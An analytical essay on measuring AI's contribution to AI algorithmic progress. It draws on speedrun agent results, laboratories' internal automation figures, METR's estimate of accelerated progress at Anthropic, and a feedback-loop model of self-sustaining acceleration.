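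The newest models METR tested were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so its results leave out Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reports results for all four on a related contest, which allows changes mainly to the optimiser and counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600.

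Fable 5 cut the step count from 3,290 to 2,726, Opus 5 to 2,920, Kimi K3 to 2,930 and GPT-5.6 Sol to 3,042. Opus 4.8 reached 3,018 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 3,234. In compute terms, Fable 5's gain was a factor of 1.21 (3,290/2,726), compared with 1.27 for the human record and 1.09 for Opus 4.8. METR's horizons are therefore probably too low for the best current models.

It is hard to say how much too low the figure is, because Prime Intellect measured catch-up. None of its 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning changes all resembled published ones. The best models stood out mainly for careful experiments, such as re-testing ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe.

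### The apple-picking model

Agents that match human records but run out of ideas after a few thousand dollars fit a model that Cunningham and Shetty proposed in spring 2026. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while agents pick faster for the same money but reach only a fraction λ of them. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples, the share of apples left is

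λ × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both humans and agents can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only humans can. In an invented example, agents can reach 30% of the apples and find them five times as fast as humans do (λ = 0.3, r_A = 1, r_H = 0.2).

| Money spent | Share that humans alone pick | Share that agents alone pick |
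|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 33.0% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 63.2% | 29.8% |

In this example, the agents are ahead until spending reaches about 1.14, their expenditure horizon. A sensible buyer would switch to people earlier, after spending 0.54 on agents, because another dollar then buys more apples from people.

The model implies that each new generation of agents gives a one-time jump in progress. Once the agents have found the improvements they can reach, progress returns to its human rate until a stronger model arrives. A second run of the same agent adds much less than the first, unlike human work, which adds about as much in its second week as in its first. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could do the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on a problem before stalling. METR's later figures of 15 to 22 hours are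 lower, though its agents started from code that other agents had already improved.

Two results would count strongly against the model. In one, an agent would start from its own finished code and gain as much again, without a stronger model or better supporting software. In the other, an agent's gains would keep pace with human gains at budgets many times its supposed horizon. Researchers have to fix the model and its expected ceiling before such a test. Because "low" means whatever an agent can reach, they could otherwise explain any success afterwards by classing it as low-hanging fruit.

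The evidence so far mostly fits, but it does not rule out a slower kind of decline. In METR's runs, the newer models gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. The gain per dollar therefore fell steeply, but total gains did not level off over that range. Three more doublings, to $80,000, would help show whether they eventually do.

The optimiser contest offers a partial test. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May 2026 agents using Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 runs and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% gain. By August people had lowered it to 2,600, well past the agents' result, as the model predicts, though they may have had AI help.

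Fable 5's run fits the model less well. It reached 3,010 steps after a day and 2,726 after almost nine days, so more than half of its gain, on a log scale, came after the first day. The model can still fit this with a high reach for Fable 5, because its starting recipe left many known improvements to find. A run of the same length starting from the human record would be more informative.

### Why 52x and 1% can both be true

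AI has found much larger efficiency gains on some small tasks than in production. Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors and asks them to make it faster. The speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* repeats the 52x figure from Anthropic's report. Over the same period, the best-known production result was AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time.

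Most of the difference comes from how much the code had already been optimised. Anthropic's script was only lightly optimised, while Google's engineers had worked on Gemini's software for years. In the speedrun, which repeats a single task, the easy gains ran out quickly. By METR's estimate, the first $50,000 of human effort bought a 14-fold gain (from 45 to 3.14 minutes), and the next $200,000 bought only about 2.3-fold. The cost of each 1% improvement rose from around $200 to $2,500.

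Slow code can also speed up by factors that are impossible for code that is already efficient. A script that used 1% of its chip's peak speed could become 52 times faster and still use only 52%, whereas a production run at 40% utilisation could become at most 2.5 times faster.

The two figures also cover different amounts of the work. The 52x figure applies to the whole script. AlphaEvolve's kernel took about 5% of Gemini's training time, so even a 52-fold speed-up of that kernel would have shortened training by only about 5%.

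An agent can get much of a gain like the 52x speedup from techniques that engineers already know, so converting it to 3.6 years of progress at the threefold yearly rate (ln 52 ÷ ln 3) would be misleading. The rise from 3x to 52x still shows that models have become much better at optimising slow code, since the task stayed the same while the models changed.

Karpathy's autoresearch project, from March 2026, falls between these extremes. He gave an agent the training code for nanochat, his small open language-model project, and let it run five-minute experiments on one H100. In about two days, it tried around 700 changes and kept about 20. Together they cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by roughly 11%, a 1.12-fold speedup (1/0.89), equivalent to 39 days of progress at the threefold rate. The changes included new settings for AdamW, a multiplier in the attention calculation and even different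 random seeds. Karpathy said the improvements were real and added up but were not yet groundbreaking research.

The 11% gain is about seven times Opus 4.8's gain on the speedrun. Karpathy had tuned nanochat himself, but many more people had been competing to make the speedrun code faster.

When agents start from older code, they can also reproduce later improvements from memory instead of discovering them. In some runs that METR started from record 12, Opus 4.7 explicitly set out to apply "known speedrun improvements", including changes from records 14 and 19. METR excluded these runs from its results. NanoGPT-Bench gave agents about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access. According to Prime Intellect, the agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

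### How well the contest represents frontier training

Although the speedrun is timed in seconds, it mostly measures savings in FLOP. By early 2025, entrants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 3, a factor of 15, and the training text from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7. If the work per token stayed about the same, the 6ND approximation implies that fewer FLOP account for nearly all of the speedup and better utilisation for only a factor of about 1.1 (15/13.7). Later improvements came from a more even mix of sources. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 of them and roughly estimates that 19 of the 28 seconds saved came from changes to the model or its training and 9 from engineering.

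METR reports that Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach each analysed progress since the original GPT-2 of 2019 and found FLOP efficiency improving by about 1.6x to 1.7x a year. This is close to the 1.58x a year that experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply for runs of around 10^18 FLOP, and well below the 3x a year for the field as a whole. A 1% gain would equal about a week of progress at the slower rate, compared with 3.3 days at 3x a year.

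The rate is slower partly because the contest excludes some of the largest sources of progress. Entrants can't improve the training data, and the fixed target leaves out post-training. The model also stays small, so a method whose advantage grows with scale shows little of the gain it would produce in a large run.

Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years, a factor of about 2.5 a year. This estimate uses a wider definition of progress, which includes cheaper computing as well as better methods. Many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun.

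Jordan tested whether the contest's gains carry over to a larger model. He scaled the October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2's score on a standard benchmark for $233, about 2.5 times less than the $576 for Karpathy's version. The same month's records had made the small model 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast to train, so about 70% of the gain carried over on a log scale, although the two comparisons used different measures of performance. Jordan expects some of the contest's tricks to fail in larger models, and 1.5 billion parameters is far below frontier size.

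Methods that would help in longer runs can also fail in the contest. The Yale students tried several optimisers that keep slow-moving averages and found that a run of fewer than 1,500 steps was too short for these optimisers. One of them, AdEMAMix, averages over tens of thousands of steps. The students thought such methods might still set records on the contest's longer track, where the model has 350 million parameters.

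The speedrun should suit agents better than most frontier training research. A run takes less than 90 seconds, scoring is automatic, and an agent can test hundreds of ideas in a few days. Even so, people have supplied about 90% of the progress since early 2025. The agents' share is probably lower for changes to training methods that need a large run to test. It could be higher for kernels, because a company can test candidates just as easily and has many more kernels to improve.

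## Whether an AI share is visible in overall progress

Published estimates of algorithmic progress are too imprecise to reveal an AI contribution of a few percent, or even a third. AI would have to roughly double the pace of progress before the effect would show up in these estimates. Better evidence comes from inside one company, Anthropic, and suggests a large speed-up since late 2025, mostly from AI helping researchers and much less from AI working on its own.

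### How large the contribution would have to be

Suppose methods improve threefold in a year and machine-found gains account for a tenth of that improvement on a log scale. Those gains amount to a factor of 3^0.1, or 1.12, and without them methods would have improved 2.69-fold. The baseline estimate by Ho and colleagues has a 95% interval of 1.8x to 6.3x a year, which is too wide to distinguish 2.69x from 3x.

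If AI's gains add to what people would have found anyway, an AI share of s multiplies the overall pace by 1/(1 − s). The table assumes that people alone would achieve threefold progress a year.

| AI's share of the year's progress | Pace compared with people alone | Yearly factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.0 | 7.6 months |
| 1% | 1.01 | 3.03 | 7.5 months |
| 10% | 1.11 | 3.4 | 6.8 months |
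| 25% | 1.33 | 4.3 | 5.7 months |
| 50% | 2 | 9.0 | 3.8 months |

If researchers repeated the 2024 study on newer models and got an equally precise answer, an AI share would be visible only if the pace of progress had changed by a factor of at least 2.3. The original 95% interval for the halving time ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months. A 95% interval covers about 3.92 standard errors, so on a log scale one standard error is ln(14.3/4.5) ÷ 3.92, or 0.295. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error √2 times as large, 0.417. The smallest change that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level is therefore a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.417), or 2.3.

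For AI's share to be detectable, the halving time would therefore have to fall from 8.4 months to about 3.7, and AI would have to supply 56% of all progress. Even if researchers knew the earlier rate exactly, the smallest detectable share would be 44%. These figures are optimistic because they leave out doubts about the method, such as Whitfill's criticism of its small exponents.

An AI share of progress would become easier to see over time, but only slowly. A 10% share sustained for five years would make methods 1.8 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between strong and weak models from the same developer, so a 1.8-fold difference would be hard to see without data on a great many models.

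Faster kernels such as AlphaEvolve's would not appear even in a perfect estimate of this kind, because it counts only FLOP.

AI's share of algorithmic progress can become substantial without changing the overall trend, if automated search finds gains that engineers would otherwise have found. A faster pace would not be enough to show that AI's share is substantial, because the cause could be more researchers or more computation for experiments.

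### Discovery and assistance

AI can also help people develop their own ideas, but the resulting gains don't count as machine-found. If a researcher thinks of a better way to represent word order, an agent might write the code, run forty small experiments and fix the bugs, so the idea reaches the next model weeks earlier.

A little AI assistance with research could add more progress than all of Google's AI-found gains with published end-to-end figures. Those gains, from AlphaEvolve's kernel and scheduling discoveries, together equal 5.7 days of progress at the threefold rate. AI assistance that made a year's research 1.6% faster (5.7 ÷ 365) would add as much.

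Amdahl's law limits this kind of help, though. If coding takes 30% of a project and AI makes it four times as fast, the project takes 0.7 + 0.3/4 = 0.775 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.29. Even instant coding would give a speed-up of only 1.43. Anthropic has met this limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

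It can be hard to tell whether an AI discovered an efficiency gain or only assisted with it. A researcher who asks an agent to "make this layer faster" may get a design that nobody suggested, which would count as machine-found, or a standard technique from the literature. Records of who did the work usually don't distinguish the two cases, which limits what the companies' own measures can show.

### The laboratories' own measures

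The most widely reported measure is the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which the company introduced in September 2026. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines the two levels that matter most so far. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

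Anthropic classified its work using internal messages and documents. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4. None of the measured work was at AL5, where a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

The 26% is a share of work, so it does not give the share of progress that came from AI. A task that Claude leads may be routine, such as preparing a data set, or it may be a search that finds a new kernel. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a count of records overstated AI's contribution, because agents held 5% of the records but had supplied only about 1.4% of the progress. The 26% could instead understate AI's contribution if Claude leads the tasks that produce the largest gains.

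Anthropic's other figures measure activity. Rai reports several of them, from the company's filing for its stock market listing, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. From July to September, engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as the 2024 average. The value of the company's internal use of Claude, at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

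Code volume is a particularly poor guide to progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure that merged code per engineer was about eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If both figures count the same thing, output per engineer rose nearly sixfold in about one quarter, far more than anyone claims research sped up.

Hours of agent work have a similar weakness. An Anthropic study published in October found that agents' total working hours first exceeded employees' in March 2026, and that by August interactive agents ran for six times as many hours as the people directing them worked. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian summary, explains that these hours cover computing and tool use and don't measure useful work. In some teams, reading all of Claude's output from interactive sessions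 could have taken more than half the working week.

Agents are often idle because human attention is scarce. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports the study's estimate that agents wait for human input during about 80% of their session time. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

OpenAI's measures show much the same pattern. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI judges that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at customer prices.

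OpenAI sorted agents' output by the type of research work. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown considerably by August. High-level planning remained a very small part. Researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but the company also had much more computation than in 2025, so the record can't be attributed to the agents alone.

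Task success is a more relevant measure. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' requests and found that success rates generally rose from January to July. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of research will probably rise more slowly than the individual measures, because researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

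The table sorts these measures by what they cover. All except the estimate in the last row come from the companies' analysis of their own records.

| Measure | Who measured it | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D work that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Delegated work, which may include discoveries |
| Code contributions written by Claude | Anthropic | Over 90% in September 2026 | Assistance |
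| Agent workdays per human workday | OpenAI | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 | Activity |
| Successful 4–8 hour tasks with human intervention | OpenAI | Over half | Assistance |
| Pace of capability gains at Anthropic | METR, with Anthropic's data | 1.9 times the earlier pace | Discovery and assistance together |

One indirect measure of AI's ability to make discoveries is the quality of its research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This suggests that Claude may be useful for choosing research directions as well as writing code, but the figure doesn't show how much more efficient the resulting models were.

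Staff surveys are a popular but unreliable way to estimate the overall speed-up. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff put the figure at about four times in a survey for Mythos Preview. But a 2025 METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey used in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

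### METR's estimate for Anthropic

As of September 2026, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI. A newer study by METR gives a figure close to a doubling. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and had access to information about training, computing capacity and unreleased models.

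METR used Anthropic's own index of benchmark results to estimate that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3. It concluded that growth in computing capacity did not explain the speed-up, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development.

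If the earlier pace is 1, the current pace is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. AI use would then account for 0.72 ÷ 1.9, or 38%, of Anthropic's current progress. The share would be 27% at the lower end of the 95% interval and 51% at the upper end, if AI still accounted for 80% of the increase. These figures exclude whatever AI had already contributed before October 2025.

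On these central figures, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.72, less than a doubling. The uncertainty is easily wide enough to allow a larger increase, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's September finding.

The 38% is a share of all progress in capability, including progress from larger training runs. AI's share of algorithmic progress would be higher. To estimate it roughly, suppose that growing computation supplied half of the earlier progress, in line with the split that Ho, Denain and colleagues found at the frontier, and contributed the same absolute amount afterwards. With earlier progress set to 1, the contribution from everything else would have risen from 0.5 to 1.4, and AI's 0.72 would be about half of that 1.4.

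Methods and data would then be improving 2.8 times as fast as before. If the earlier rate was threefold a year, the new rate would be 3^2.8, or about 22-fold a year. That is possible, but higher than nearly all published estimates of frontier progress, which is one reason to be cautious about the 1.9.

METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks with easily checked answers. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration. But the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up development further.

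Outsiders can't check the result either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and by METR's account it removed most of the evidence that best supported the conclusions. METR therefore asks readers to rely on its judgment more than usual. METR is still a better source on this question than Anthropic, which has told potential investors that its internal use of Claude accelerates development.

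Better data make smaller contributions visible. METR's 95% interval implies a standard error of 0.16 on a log scale, so a speed-up of about 1.37 times would have been distinguishable from no speed-up. The smallest detectable AI share would therefore have been about 27%, compared with 56% for two estimates like the one from 2024. An AI share of a few percent would still be too small to detect.

Most of the speed-up seems to come from AI helping human researchers. According to Diario Popular, Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, and development does not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that these could soon matter more. The 38% therefore can't be compared directly with the gains from AlphaEvolve or the speedrun agents, because AI could account for more than a third of one company's progress even if the algorithms it found itself accounted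 for only a hundredth.

### When progress would accelerate by itself

A company can double its pace once by giving every researcher a good assistant. Progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI sped up research enough to produce the next improvement sooner. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress in AI capabilities speeds up without more outside inputs, such as researchers or training computation.

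Their model follows a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. An elasticity measures how strongly each step responds to the one before it: if a 1% increase in an input raises the output by 2%, the elasticity is 2. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives the condition for acceleration:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

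The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A 2.72-fold (e-fold) rise in effective compute adds about 6.5 points to the index.

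With these values, the condition becomes 1 × r × 6.5 > 1, where r is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point. The condition holds when r exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 points, to the index. With a return to research of 1, research effort also has to double over those 4.5 points to keep the pace up, which is the same 15% a point (ln 2 ÷ 4.5).

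The actual response appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clearly established benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points, which gives ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The loop's strength is then 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

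They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Research output also tends to rise by less than people's productivity on their own tasks, because research needs computation as well as labour. Both points suggest the true average is below 9%.

To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, researchers would have needed a productivity gain of e^(16/6.5), or nearly 12-fold. Diario Popular reports that in informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, some employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. But those were the highest answers, and that model probably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raises the gain required.

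An average can also hide a recent rise. In a hypothetical example, productivity rises from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six. The average gain is still 9% per point, but the gain over the last six is 16% per point (ln(4/1.5) ÷ 6), which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

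The threshold itself depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress, as the formula shows when other values go in.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 15% |
| 2.5x, the frontier estimate from Gundlach and colleagues | 3x | 18% |
| 10x, Anson Ho's best guess | 3x | 7% |
| 3x | 10x (invented) | 32% |

At 10x a year, the estimated 9% would already be above the threshold. The last row matters because research effort is probably growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grows much faster but algorithms don't improve much faster, the return to research is lower than the calculation assumes. The 15% is therefore useful mainly for showing which numbers matter, and Cunningham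 and colleagues call the calibration very rough.

### A lasting acceleration or a spurt

The loop can weaken after a strong start, which would make the acceleration one of the "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues expect. Suppose AI improves only one of two parts of training that initially use equal compute. At first, a 1% efficiency gain in that part raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once the part is nine times as efficient, it accounts for a tenth of the remaining compute. Another 1% gain there then raises overall efficiency by only 0.1%, so feedback through this part is a fifth as strong as at the start.

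Machine-found gains so far fit this pattern fairly well, since many of them are in kernels. AI assistance covers a wider range of tasks, so its effects could last longer. It would still be limited if people had to review the results or choose the directions, and Anthropic's experience with code review suggests this is already happening.

Those who expect AI's contribution to keep growing can point to the speed of recent changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 to mastering the benchmark fifteen months later. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Mythos Preview delivered at least half a year of normal progress in two months, and asks whether that was the start of a faster trend.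 One model is not enough to tell, but METR's later estimate makes a temporary jump a less likely explanation.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 work examines whether automated AI research could cause a "software intelligence explosion". According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson's estimates from historical data imply that algorithmic progress does not accelerate without additional feedback. The case for an explosion therefore depends on how much AI adds to research, which data from before capable coding agents can't settle.

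The main argument on the other side is that algorithmic progress has depended on growing computation. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains required large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which effective compute is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles effective compute, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until T grows, even if AI invents the better algorithms.

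Experiments also need computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other preparatory runs took 90% of OpenAI's R&D computation in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. If ideas become plentiful but the computation for testing them does not, more AI researchers would add little to progress. The one study that tried to measure how well labour can replace experimental computation was inconclusive.

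Agents may also run out of improvements they can find, as in the apple-picking model. Much progress may come from better data, where AI's contribution is harder to measure. A lasting acceleration is still possible. Developers may have concentrated on methods for large runs because they kept getting more computation, and if their supply were fixed, they might look harder for methods that improve small runs.

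Expert opinion is divided. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The forecasts cover different events, and AI improved considerably between them, so only part of the gap reflects disagreement.

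More data may not end the dispute. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop at which participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid automation or an early plateau. Some saw researchers' use of AI as the first stage of a feedback loop, while others compared it to using modern programming languages or spreadsheets. The two groups made different assumptions about how research works, so they could interpret the same evidence differently. For example, METR's 1.9 could be an early point on a rising curve or a one-time increase from better assistants.

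A longer record would help separate these two readings. After a one-time step, the pace would stay at about 1.9 times the old one, or fall back as the remaining tasks became bottlenecks. With self-sustaining acceleration, the pace would keep rising even if a company's staff and computation stopped growing. No leading company has kept both constant for long, so researchers need detailed figures on them to correct for their growth.

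### What the companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues name three large gaps in the public data: how fast algorithms improve inside the companies; how R&D spending is divided among people, data, experiments and AI agents; and how much models contribute directly to research. To fill the third gap, they suggest publishing the share of technical advances produced by AI. They found no public data on how much of the companies' R&D budgets goes to running AI agents.

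They also suggest experiments in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation and compares their progress. AI agents could stand in for some of the people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. Their answers would again be opinions, but at least they would be about research output instead of hours or lines of code.

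If a company published the share of its advances that AI found, weighted by the size of each advance, that figure would come closest to measuring AI's contribution directly. Suppose a company adopts one AI-found improvement that makes training 1% more efficient and one human-found improvement that makes it 10% more efficient. AI found half of the advances, but its share of the log gain is 9.5% (ln 1.01 ÷ ln(1.01 × 1.10)).
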